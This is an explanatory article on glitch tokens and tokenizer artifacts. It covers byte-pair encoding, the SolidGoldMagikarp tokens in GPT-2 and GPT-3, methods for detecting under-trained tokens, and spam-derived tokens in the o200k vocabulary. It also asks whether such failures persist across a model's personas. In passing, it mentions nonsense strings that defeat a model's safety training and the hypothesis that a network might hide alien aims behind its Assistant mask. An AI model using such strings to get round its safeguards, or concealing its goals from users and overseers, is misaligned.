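# Glitch tokens and tokenizer artifacts as signs of the network beneath a language model's personas

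## Tokenizers, personas and how to tell them apart

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. The network works on numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into pieces called tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a few bytes. The network takes in a sequence of these numbers and produces another number, which the tokenizer turns back into text.

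Some odd behaviors of language models start at this step. The string " SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2, became notorious for making models behave erratically when it appeared in a prompt. Tokens with such effects are called glitch tokens. Many people also attribute wrong counts of the letters in "strawberry" to the tokenizer. A user can have one model answer as a polite assistant, a pirate or a Victorian governess. These characters differ in tone, opinions and what they claim to know, but they all depend on the same tokenizer and network. A failure that persists across characters may therefore be a sign of the underlying machinery, depending on which part of the system produces it.

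### From text to numbers and back

Most models build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a data compression technique. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to split words. The algorithm starts from single characters, counts every pair of adjacent symbols in a body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. It repeats this for a chosen number of merges, which is its only setting.

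An invented corpus consists of "car" five times, "cart" three times and "art" four times. The letters "a" and "r" are adjacent in all twelve words, more often than any other pair, so they merge first.

| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + r | 12 | ar |
| 2 | c + ar | 8 | car |
| 3 | ar + t | 4 | art |

If merging stops there, the vocabulary has seven entries, four letters and three merges: a (1), c (2), r (3), t (4), ar (5), car (6), art (7). Real vocabularies work the same way but are much larger. GPT-2's has 50,257 entries, and the one used by Google's Gemma models has 256,000.

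To encode "cart", the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The letters c-a-r-t become c-ar-t, then car-t. The third merge joins "ar" and "t", but no separate "ar" remains, so the result is 6, 4. Three other sequences decode to the same word: 2, 7 (c-art); 2, 5, 4 (c-ar-t); and 2, 1, 3, 4 (c-a-r-t). The tokenizer never produces them when it encodes "cart". Its actual output, 6, 4, is called the canonical tokenization.

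The toy vocabulary also has a flaw that real ones share. After the third merge, the corpus contains only tokens 6, 4 and 7. Token 5, "ar", was needed to build "car" and "art" and no longer occurs in the corpus, but it stays in the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found such leftovers in real models, for instance " TheNitrome" in GPT-2's vocabulary, a fragment of the longer token " TheNitromeFan". A network trained on the toy corpus would not receive token 5 as input until somebody typed "tar", which encodes as 4, 5. Land and Bartolo call a token under-trained if it appeared rarely or never in training. They distinguish these from unreachable tokens, which no text can produce. To find the unreachable ones, they decode each token to a string, encode the string again, and check whether the same number comes back.

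Inside the network, each number selects one row of a large table of learned values. This row is the token's embedding, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. Nothing in the number 6 records that "car" has three letters or begins with "c"; whatever the network holds about spelling, it had to learn from text. The layers of the network then combine the vectors of all the tokens so far into a final vector h. A second table, the output embeddings (in some models the same table again), supplies a vector e for every entry in the vocabulary, and the probability of entry i as the next token is

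P(i) = exp(e_i · h) / Σ_j exp(e_j · h)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the toy corpus "t" follows the token "car" in three cases out of eight, so a well-trained network would give token 4 a probability near 0.375 at that point. The system draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. Every reply of a chatbot comes out of this loop.

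Developers build the tokenizer before they train the network, often on a smaller body of text. Training then adjusts the embeddings, which are weights, but leaves the tokenizer's merge rules unchanged. Different networks can share a tokenizer. GPT-J and Phi-2, which come from different developers, both use GPT-2's. Many developers also reserve spare entries in the vocabulary so that later training can give them a use without changing the tokenizer.

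### Base models, post-training and the characters they play

Developers train the network in two broad stages. In pre-training, they have it predict the next token across a vast collection of text, which produces a base model. A base model has no fixed character, so it continues a court judgment as a court judgment and a forum quarrel as a quarrel. In post-training, developers adjust the weights on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" until the Assistant replies the way they want. A persona is the character the model then presents, either this default Assistant or another that a prompt sets up.

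The base model's habits persist beneath the persona. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue format. The model continued the line as a fragment of a programmer's notebook file, with closing brackets and a Python version number, instead of writing a poem.

A common account treats the model as a simulator of characters. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, define the simulator as the base model together with the sampling loop, and the characters as "simulacra" that exist only while the loop runs. They argue that the model maintains a range of possible characters at each point, which the conversation narrows. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot agrees to think of an object without choosing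 one. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the last reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own. A user who provokes a chatbot into threats has not uncovered its real self, because "there is no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". Their account still allows for traits that belong to no character. They imagine a model whose weights date from before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. When it plays a well-informed character, it names France as the reigning champion. The out-of-date answer comes from the weights, so any other well-informed character on the same model would presumably give it too.

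Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the base model can simulate. On their account, the Assistant's traits explain most of what users see, but errors need a separate explanation. Suppose a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, may not know the boiling point, or may be using the number for a purpose outside the story, such as a coded message. Marks and colleagues liken miscounting the letters in "strawberry" to the second case, because the underlying network lacks the answer and so the Assistant lacks it too. They similarly treat certain nonsense strings that defeat a model's safety training as "bugs" in the network that spoil its rendering of the Assistant, and they compare the effect to getting a fictional character drunk.

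In other cases the persona disappears altogether. Some assistants, when asked to repeat one word many times, eventually produce text that resembles their pre-training data. Claude Opus 4.5, when given only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, replied with many lines of Python code.

These are explanations after the fact, and Marks and colleagues offer them as hypotheses. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the Assistant character accounts for. At one extreme is the view that the network has alien aims of its own and uses the Assistant only as a mask. At the other is the view that the network is a neutral engine and all goals belong to the characters. This dispute matters little for tokenizer artifacts, because a list of merge rules has no aims on either view. A property of the network beneath the personas need not belong to a hidden agent.

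### Three levels at which a persona could matter

A persona could affect which tokens the text becomes (the encoding level), what the network computes from them (the processing level), or what the model writes (the output level). Each level requires a different kind of evidence.

A persona prompt doesn't change how the tokenizer encodes the user's text. The prompt is more text placed before the user's, and the tokenizer applies the same merges to both, regardless of meaning. So "cart" becomes 6, 4 whether the persona is a pirate or a governess.

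The one exception is the join between the two. If a prompt ends in "c" and the next text is "art", the tokenizer receives "cart" and produces tokens 6 and 4, not the token 7 that "art" would produce alone. This rarely happens between a persona and a user's message. BPE tokenizers usually do not merge across word boundaries, and chat systems separate the turns with special tokens, which the tokenizer handles apart from ordinary text. The guarantee also covers only the text that the model receives. A persona that likes to spell things out may lead the model to write "c-a-r-t", and those letters then enter the sequence as separate tokens.

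A persona clearly affects how a model processes text. The embedding of token 6 is the same in every conversation, but the later layers mix in information from everything that came before, including the persona prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured the internal activity of three models while they played several hundred roles, and extracted the main directions in which the roles differed. Between 4 and 19 directions captured 70% of the variation among roles. The same directions accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of all variation in the models' activity across 18,777 ordinary Assistant replies. In Gemma 2 27B, whose base version is public, the directions were nearly identical before and after post-training.

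The percentages measure how much ordinary activity lies along persona directions, not how much activity a persona prompt causes. Most of the variation lies elsewhere, probably in the content and syntax of the replies. A persona can change a lot inside the network and still leave a lot unchanged, and these figures don't show whether it changes how the network handles a particular token.

Results at the output level depend heavily on what researchers measure. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models answered a questionnaire on ADHD as characters with symptoms of high, moderate or low intensity. Persona assignment accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the characters' own scores, and the choice of model for 0.3%. But the personas differed in the same trait that the questionnaire measures, so persona assignment was almost certain to account for a large share of the variance.

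In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models play the characters of forty stories and stopped at 3,846 decision points. At each one they reran the model without the character's personality and goals, keeping only the name, location and factual memories. A judge model then placed each action on a five-step scale, from giving way to crossing a line by force or deceit. In about three choices out of four, the model's default already fell within what the persona called for, and the persona demonstrably changed the step in fewer than one in five. A model can therefore seem to play a character faithfully when its default behaviour already fits the persona. Similarly, if a model with a "clumsy" persona fumbles a word, we can't tell whether the persona caused it until someone tries the word with no persona.

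### What makes a behavior a signature

A signature here is a behavior that stays the same across one model's personas and differs between models. For example, two models might fail at a task, such as repeating a given string, at the following invented rates under three personas.

| | Assistant | Pirate | Schoolteacher | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Model B | 20% | 10% | 30% | 20% |

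A simple measure is the share of the variance in failure rate that lies between models. The overall mean is 52.5%, and the squared distances of the six cells from it add up to 6,587.5. Replacing each cell with its model's mean, which is 32.5 points above or below the overall mean, gives a sum of 6 × 32.5² = 6,337.5. The share between models is therefore 6,337.5 / 6,587.5, or 96.2%. The same calculation with the persona means (55, 45 and 57.5) gives 2.7%, and the remaining 1.1% reflects personas that act differently in the two models.

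With repeated samples it is better to correct for noise. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) does this with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = (MS_between − MS_within) / (MS_between + (k − 1) · MS_within)

where MS stands for the mean square, a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom, and k is the number of samples per group. That work groups by persona, to see how much of a model's writing style the persona explains: about half in Qwen3-4B, averaged over seven features, and only a sixth in MiniMax-M2-Her. Grouping by model instead, with the three personas as the samples, gives 0.97 for the table above.

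A failure that stays the same across personas is not enough to identify a model, because all models may share it. If A and B both failed about 91% of the time under every persona, the behavior would be stable, but the share of variation between models would be zero. The failure might reveal a good deal about language models in general, but it would not distinguish A from B.

The share also depends on which models and personas go into the table, so a percentage means little without a list of them. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) examined how much simulated participants commented when different models played them. As the mixture grew from two models to four, the share of variance explained by a participant's own model rose from 10.2% to 31.7%, while the share explained by the persona fell from 8.6% to 5.6%.

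A small persona share of the variance does not prove that personas make no difference. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to users' one-sided attachment, found that its four characters accounted for only 3.1% of the random-effect variance in overall scores. Its researchers had set a stricter test in advance, under which they would call the effect of character negligible only if its standard deviation was below 15% of the residual standard deviation. It was about 20%, so they reported a minor effect and did not claim invariance. They also noted that four characters are few to estimate from, so a table with three personas calls for at least as much caution.

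A persona can also fail on purpose. If the schoolteacher is replaced with a dunce whom the prompt instructs to garble everything, model A's failure rate stays at 85%, but model B's jumps from 30% to 95%. The share between models drops from 96% to 39%, although neither network has changed. Since a persona can always add failures, a more informative test is whether any persona can remove them. This calls for personas with every reason to succeed, such as a proofreader who checks each letter. It also helps to vary the string, because the dunce garbles ordinary words along with the odd ones, whereas a failure caused by one badly learned token should occur only with that token.

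Even so, the written reply may not be enough to identify the cause. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers have trained to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might simulate a well-informed character who plays dumb, or a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who sincerely doesn't know. Both could give the same reply, word for word. Models with public weights allow a check that no character can affect. Land and Bartolo compute their indicators of under-training from the embeddings alone, without a prompt. In OLMo v1.7, a model with open training data, those indicators tracked both how often each token had appeared in training and how badly the model did at repeating it.

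## The SolidGoldMagikarp tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3

Rumbelow and Watkins found these tokens by accident in January 2023, while looking for prompts that would make a language model produce a chosen word. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) gives the technical details. Their method searched among the token embeddings, so they wanted to know how the embeddings were laid out. They grouped the tokens of the GPT-2 vocabulary by k-means clustering, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k centers, moves each center to the mean of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. To see what a group had in common, they looked up the tokens nearest its center.

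Most groups held words of related meaning, but the tokens nearest the centers were often unrelated to the rest. The same few strings kept appearing there, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". In GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, their embeddings lay near the centroid, the average of all the embeddings, rather than near zero as the researchers had first guessed. GPT-J's " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.063 from the centroid, while the average token was 1.003 away. In the largest GPT-2, the odd tokens were instead unusually far from the centroid. "rawdownload" was 3.34 away, compared with 1.84 for the average token.

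A web search explained little about the strings, so they asked ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

### What the models answered

To test the tokens, they wrote twelve versions of a request to repeat a string, with slightly different wording and quotation marks. They used requests of this kind to test the whole vocabulary on davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The model failed to repeat a few thousand tokens. They then gave these to ChatGPT in lists of fifty, and it failed to repeat 374. They called 241 of those "merely confused". These were mostly word fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". They called the other 133 "truly weird", a category they admitted was fuzzy.

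The replies to the glitch tokens varied a lot. ChatGPT repeated " guiActiveUn" as "reception" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". Davinci-instruct-beta often evaded the request ("I can't hear you") or told the user that they lacked authorization. It answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." Sometimes it produced a different glitch token from the one in the prompt. Roughly 15% of many thousands of replies contained " newcom", an ordinary fragment that the models could repeat easily.

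In other cases ChatGPT replied as if the token were a blank. A reader asked it to repeat "There once was a Mechdragon from New Orleans", and it wrote "a person" in place of the glitch token. Another asked in Japanese who Zeus was, using a glitch token for the name. ChatGPT introduced itself as ChatGPT, which is a sensible answer if the name is missing from the question. This suggests one way a persona prompt could affect the reply. If a token gives the network no usable information, the answer has to come from the rest of the prompt, which includes the persona prompt.

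Some glitch tokens also produced varying replies to the same prompt at temperature 0, the setting at which the system always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random. The reply should have been the same every time, but " guiActiveUn" produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that rounding errors were responsible. Under the formula for P(i) given earlier, a difference of 0.01 in e · h makes one token only about 1% more probable than another, so a tiny error can reverse their order. One reader reported that probabilities also shifted by around 1% between identical calls on ordinary prompts. If Rumbelow and Watkins were right, the glitch tokens exposed existing errors by leaving several continuations nearly tied. Other glitch tokens gave consistent replies, such as " Dragonbound", which produced the single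 word "Deity" under all twelve wordings.

When a chatbot says "I can't do that", it looks like a character refusing, so it matters whether the failures also occur in base models, which have no Assistant character to refuse. Rumbelow and Watkins tested three base models by giving each one three examples of a string followed by its exact copy, then a fourth string to copy.

| Model | Glitch tokens copied | English words copied | Nonsense strings copied |
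|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2, largest | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

So the failure can occur without post-training or an Assistant. It happens with strings that the tokenizer turns into a single unfamiliar token. A strange-looking string isn't enough to cause it, since GPT-J copied every nonsense string, and the tokenizer would normally split those into familiar tokens.

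### How a token ends up untrained

The usual explanation is that the tokenizer and the network are trained on different text. Developers select and filter the network's training text separately, so a string can appear often enough in the tokenizer's corpus to become a token but be missing from the text used to train the network. The network is then never trained on the token and cannot learn what it stands for.

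How training changes the embedding depends on the model's design. GPT-J has separate tables for input and output. If a token never appears in the input, the only thing that changes its row in the input table is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights slightly at every step. The row therefore stays near its random starting value or fades toward zero. If each step removes a fraction c, then (1 − c)^n of the starting value is left after n steps. With a hypothetical c of one in 100,000, about 5% would remain after 300,000 steps.

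GPT-2 uses the same table for both purposes, so the rows of absent tokens do move. The output formula sums over the whole vocabulary at every step, and training reduces the probability of every token that did not come next. Let t be the token that did, and let the loss be −log P(t). For any other token i, the gradient with respect to its row is P(i) · h, so a simple training step with learning rate η changes the row by

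Δe_i = −η · P(i) · h

Training moves the embeddings of tokens that never occur in almost the same way, always away from the current h, so they drift together. Glitch tokens' embeddings therefore move away from their starting values in GPT-2, which shares one table between input and output. The common claim that they stay near those values is correct for GPT-J's separate input table.

Land and Bartolo point out that the shared direction lets the network give all these tokens very low output scores, which is useful in training because they are never the right prediction. A request to repeat one then fails both because the input vector carries little information about which token it was and because the network has learned never to output it.

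For GPT-3, this is an inference. GPT-3 gave the strangest replies, but its embeddings were not public, so Rumbelow and Watkins couldn't locate the tokens in them. They suggested that lack of training might partly explain the tokens' behavior. Later work has adopted this explanation, and *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens to their appearing too rarely in the pre-training text to form a stable embedding.

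### The counting forum

"SolidGoldMagikarp" was the username of a Reddit user who took part in r/counting, a forum where people count upward together, one number per comment. Readers of the discovery post found the name in a public code repository, in a table of the forum's most active members that also included TheNitromeFan, Smartstocks, Adinida and RandomRedditorWithNo. Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, gives 163,477 posts for the user at the top of the table, davidjl123. A scrape of Reddit would contain such names many thousands of times, and a developer who wanted good prose would have good reason to remove the counting threads.

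The token numbers offer some support. BPE numbers its merges in the order it makes them, and *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* uses this order as evidence about the tokenizer's corpus. " TheNitrome" is number 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42090. If the fragment had often occurred outside the full name, it would have been more frequent than the name and probably merged much earlier. Still, the names' route from the forum into the vocabulary is inferred, and some readers thought that they came from the code repository instead of the comments. Others noticed that ChatGPT returned numbers for some of the usernames ("182" for " TheNitromeFan", later "406" for " Smartstocks") and suspected that the network had been trained on them among the counts, which would mean the tokens were rare in training but not absent.

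*Glitch Token Catalog* checked whether glitch tokens are rare in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data in 20,610 files. "EStreamFrame" occurred in none of them and "catentry" in four. Most documented glitch tokens were similarly rare, but ".[" appeared in 20,604 files, so rarity does not explain every case. *Glitch Token Catalog* suggests, as an intuition, that a token can also go wrong when it doesn't help the network predict what follows, as with a Japanese word in the middle of English text. The recreated data may differ from what OpenAI used.

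There is better evidence for the first step of the mechanism in StarCoder2, an open model for writing code. Its developers published the text they trained its tokenizer on. Land and Bartolo traced several of the model's long under-trained tokens to a single document, which showed how long a Java variable name can be and was enough by itself to put those tokens in the vocabulary.

### A systematic search

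The posts that reported the discovery studied one vocabulary and involved a lot of sorting by hand. Land and Bartolo replaced this with an automated procedure, which they ran on 24 open models. It ranks tokens by their weights, then checks the most suspicious ones with prompts. They describe it as the first automated method to work reliably across many models.

For models with separate tables, the indicator is simply the length of the input embedding, since weight decay leaves untrained rows short. For models with a shared table, the researchers start from tokens that nobody has used, such as reserved entries, and average their output embeddings into a reference vector u. They then measure how far each embedding e points away from it:

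C = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

The value is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A token with a small C has drifted in the same direction as the unused ones.

They then used three prompts to test the 2% of tokens that each indicator ranked as most suspect, leaving out the unreachable ones. The first prompt describes a device that repeats its input exactly and shows a long run of examples with the token as both input and output. The second describes a "helpful assistant" that explains phrases, followed by a question about what the token means. The third repeats the token many times for the model to continue. Land and Bartolo counted a token as confirmed only if the highest probability the model gave it under any of the three prompts was below 1%.

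"Fishing for Magikarp" typically confirmed between 5% and 50% of the tokens it tested as under-trained, or about 0.1% to 1% of a model's whole vocabulary. Some models were far outside this range, including Qwen1.5 32B, with 2,450 of 2,966 tested tokens confirmed, and Jamba, with 6 of 1,280. The paper also tested OLMo's whole vocabulary and confirmed 191 of 49,575 tokens, 175 of which were already in the 2% ranked most likely to be under-trained.

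Among networks that use the GPT-2 vocabulary, they confirmed 49 and 67 tokens in the two GPT-2 models, 103 in Phi-2 and 200 in GPT-J, out of 999 tested in each. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, the model it is usually associated with. The researchers think this is probably because the later networks learned from text further removed from the tokenizer's corpus. GPT-NeoX, which has a tokenizer built from its own training data, had only 10 confirmed tokens. Whether a token is a glitch token thus depends on the network as well as the vocabulary.

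The share also depends on how hard the test is. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed at any of these. They found 7,895 among 182,517 tokens, or 4.3%. Many models miscount the letters of ordinary words, so this definition probably includes tokens that the networks have learned well. Land and Bartolo's stricter rule misses some troublesome tokens, but it counts only those that a model fails to repeat under prompts designed to make repetition almost inevitable.

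### What a persona could change

A single neighboring character can change how the tokenizer encodes these strings. Directly after a quotation mark, "rawdownload" is token 30905, and ChatGPT had trouble repeating it. After a space, the same letters become two ordinary tokens, " raw" and "download", which ChatGPT repeated correctly. When Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model, about the game studio "The Nitrome", it gave an appropriate answer. Without the space, "TheNitrome" is one token, and the model's answer was about curry dishes. Removing the space before "SolidGoldMagikarp" only partly helped, because the second part, "GoldMagikarp", is also a glitch token. A reader who tried it got "solid sectarian" back.

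A persona prompt doesn't change the tokens of the user's text or their embeddings, but it could still affect how later layers process a poor embedding. *GlitchProber* (2024) compared the internal activity of a Llama 2 model on 6,425 prompts with glitch tokens and the same number with normal tokens. The internal states clustered around a common center for normal tokens but were widely scattered for glitch tokens. The network also distributed its attention over the prompt differently in the two cases. The comparison did not vary the persona, so it shows that the processing is abnormal but not whether a persona could change it.

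The words that models produced for these tokens depended on both the model and the prompt. *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a Twitter post from three days before the discovery post, reports that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 answered " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute" very reliably. Text-davinci-002 gave "disperse", and the post's author was already using such replies to match chat models with their base models. With a differently worded request, another user got "disperse" from text-davinci-003. When a third user asked that model to list words associated with the token, the list began with "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate, Divide". These words are close in meaning, so the network probably represented the token as something close to "distribute" whatever the task. For " gmaxwell", the username of a Bitcoin developer, the same request produced "Cryptocurrency"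 and "Blockchain", so some of these embeddings evidently contained accurate information about what their tokens referred to.

No published experiment seems to have tested the same glitch tokens across different prompted personas. The detection studies reviewed in *GlitchPatch* (2026) vary the task or the wording of the prompt. Others deliberately keep the speaker fixed. Li and colleagues began the models' answers for them, with phrases such as "Of course!", to keep refusals out of the results. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, relays tests of DeepSeek's models that used a single instruction, to repeat the requested string and nothing else. The models still mistook " Nameeee" for emoji or a mathematical expression. Land and Bartolo's three prompts do change the speaker, from a device to an assistant to no speaker, and every confirmed token failed with all three.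 But the task changes along with the speaker, and they combined the results instead of comparing them.

The closest thing to direct evidence is an anecdote. Watkins prompted a GPT-3 model about " Leilan", a glitch token named after a game character, and the model wrote an interview with the character's creator. He continued the interview by asking whether Leilan and " petertodd", another glitch token, were the same character. In the seven answers he posted, the creator said no five times and yes twice, with a different reason each time. Although the creator's claims varied, the model misread the token in all seven answers. None contained the name "petertodd", and one explained that "Leilan and Leilan" were two separate characters. The interview already used the name Leilan many times, which made the substitution more likely, but text-davinci-003 also made it in stories without an interviewee.

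Such stories tempted some readers to see a personality behind the tokens. One of them told GPT-3 that a list of glitch tokens was the coded language of some unknown thing, and asked it to write how that thing would describe itself. The model wrote "I am a powerful being". As a control, he removed the list and the model wrote "I am a sentient being", so the idea of a being came from the request.

An experiment on a model with public weights would take little compute. It would need perhaps fifty confirmed glitch tokens, fifty well-trained tokens of similar length and fifty nonsense strings made of ordinary tokens. Each would be tested with several personas, including the careful proofreader suggested earlier, with a neutral prompt of the same length, and with no persona at all. The experimenter should check that each string is tokenized the same way in every prompt, then record whether the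 model returns the right string and what it writes when it doesn't. A persona might not change how often the model returns the right string but still affect whether it answers with an apology, an insult or the word "distribute". Repeating the test on other models with the same vocabulary would show whether the wrong words vary more between personas or between models.

A confirmed token has a probability below 1%, or odds of less than 1 to 99. To raise it to 50%, a persona would have to increase the token's score e · h by at least ln 99, about 4.6, relative to all the competing tokens. Land and Bartolo's device prompt doesn't achieve this even though it includes a long run of correct copies, and a sentence about a meticulous proofreader is unlikely to do better. The persona might succeed indirectly by leading the model to write the string in smaller, well-trained pieces, so the test should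 record which tokens the model used. This would work only if the network has learned how the token is spelled, and an untrained embedding lacks that kind of information.

### The patch of February 2023

ChatGPT's responses to the tokens changed before anyone announced a fix. When asked to repeat " Smartstocks", it first said "Followers", then "406" a couple of weeks later, and after that it stopped at the opening quotation mark. On 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post, Rumbelow noticed that ChatGPT no longer had trouble with the tokens. Another user found that it could repeat and understand every string they tried. In the Playground, OpenAI's web interface for developers, the GPT-3 models were as glitchy as before, and davinci-instruct-beta still produced very strange replies.

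OpenAI could have changed the replies by training the model further on the missing strings, filtering the input, or switching to a new model with a different vocabulary. The replies alone don't show which it did. Its later chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, do share a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while text-davinci-003 had the old one of 50,257. A tokenizer without an entry for " SolidGoldMagikarp" splits the name into ordinary tokens, so the network never receives the glitch token.

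Whatever method OpenAI used, it changed the system and removed the problem for everyone overnight. Before that, users had got ChatGPT to repeat a few of the tokens with elaborate prompts, but nobody had reported a persona that could repeat them all. The fix did not extend to systems that OpenAI had left alone or did not control. Phi-2, which Microsoft released that December, still had " SolidGoldMagikarp" among its under-trained tokens.

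The larger vocabulary had its own glitch tokens. In June 2023, four months after the patch, GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Willison found that the string was a single token, number 23282, and linked it to the counting forum's record holder. When Land and Bartolo tested other suspect tokens on OpenAI's models a year later, every model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. Some of these models wrote the wrong string and then failed to distinguish it from the one they had received.

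## One vocabulary in several models: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and gpt-oss

OpenAI introduced the o200k vocabulary with GPT-4o in May 2024. It has about 200,000 entries, twice as many as GPT-4's, and OpenAI kept it for o1, o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. In August 2025 the company released two models with public weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Their tokenizer is o200k plus some extra tokens for marking up conversations, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

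All these models therefore receive the same tokens for the same text. If one of them can repeat a phrase and another can't, the cause must be in the networks or the software around them. Comparing them with a model that splits the phrase differently shows what the vocabulary contributes.

### How spam became vocabulary

Days after GPT-4o came out, MIT Technology Review reported that Chinese spam websites had polluted the data used to build its tokenizer. Many of the long Chinese tokens were advertisements for gambling or pornography. One of them, 天天中彩票, means roughly "win the lottery every day". Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* quotes the article at length.

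The English phrase could hardly become a token, because BPE tokenizers usually do not merge across spaces. Chinese has no spaces between words, so BPE can merge a whole slogan into one token if the slogan is frequent enough. Spammers make their slogans that frequent by repeating them. *Speculating LLMs’ Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a news page from a public web corpus. The page's text is mostly ordinary, but the name of one betting game appears 67 times at its top and bottom.

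The researchers also reproduced the effect by training a new tokenizer on a public corpus to which they had added web pages about a Japanese adult-film actress, at 0.5% of the text. Her name became token 181,497, close to its number in o200k, 185,946. They take 0.5% as an estimate of the share of such pages in GPT-4o's Chinese training data, but token numbers reflect only the text used to build the tokenizer, and OpenAI may have trained the network on cleaner text.

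Zhang and colleagues had experts label the Chinese tokens of three or more characters in o200k. The experts marked 773 as spam or other junk, including 459 for gambling and 219 for adult content. An automated version of the check found 17 such tokens in the vocabulary of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and the researchers report none in GPT-4's. The counts are safer to use than the percentages, because the paper's abstract gives the share of long Chinese tokens related to gambling and pornography as "more than 23%", while its table gives about 41%.

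They then asked ten OpenAI models to explain and to repeat both these tokens and normal Chinese tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Vocabulary | Normal, explained | Spam, explained | Normal, repeated | Spam, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4's | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | o200k | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
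| GPT-4o | o200k | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | o200k | 84.8 | 31.2 | 91.0 | 35.4 |
| o3-mini | o200k | 89.0 | 30.7 | 89.6 | 33.1 |

GPT-4 Turbo repeated every spam phrase, because its tokenizer cuts them into shorter, familiar tokens. It still did 14 points worse at explaining them than normal tokens, so part of the drop in the other models probably comes from the phrases themselves, which are obscure and sometimes indecent. Repetition is the cleaner measure. The nine o200k models repeated between 33% and 60% of the phrases, and since the tokens were identical, the differences must come from the networks.

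### Testing GPT-5 with the help of gpt-oss

GPT-5's weights are secret, but it shares its token numbers with gpt-oss. In September 2025 a researcher used the public gpt-oss embeddings to look for suspicious entries, then sent the corresponding text to GPT-5. The measure was the norm, or length, of each token's input embedding:

‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e₂₈₈₀²)

About 936 entries had norms near 2, mostly reserved tokens and bytes that rarely or never appear in text. Among English tokens, " accordingly" (246.7) and " code" (243.7) had the highest norms. Among tokens with characters outside the basic Latin set, the highest were a mix of Chinese spam and pieces of Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus.

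One of the tokens the researcher found is the Abkhaz word for "population", ауааԥсыра. When asked to repeat it, GPT-5 answered ആളുകൾ, which means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. The answer is in the wrong language but close in meaning, much as " SolidGoldMagikarp" became "distribute" in one GPT-3 model and "disperse" in another. GPT-5 had evidently learned something about the token's meaning without learning to reproduce it.

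In a larger test, the researcher asked five models to translate the fifty Chinese tokens with the highest norms into English and name the language of each, with four tries per token. As a control, the researcher put the same questions to Claude 4, an Anthropic model with a different tokenizer, and it always answered correctly. This shows that a model can translate the phrases when it receives them in other pieces. Japanese also counted as a correct language because some of the phrases could be either Chinese or Japanese, so good guesses about the language may have raised the scores slightly.

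In the four rows below, the numbers are correct answers out of four. The published results do not separate two correct answers from three.

| Phrase | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 留下些什么吧 ("leave something behind") | 2–3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 购彩官网 ("official lottery site") | 4 | 1 | 2–3 | 4 | 0 |
| 热这里只有精品 ("hot, only quality here") | 4 | 4 | 2–3 | 1 | 0 |
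| 久久综合网 (probably an adult site) | 4 | 1 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 4 |

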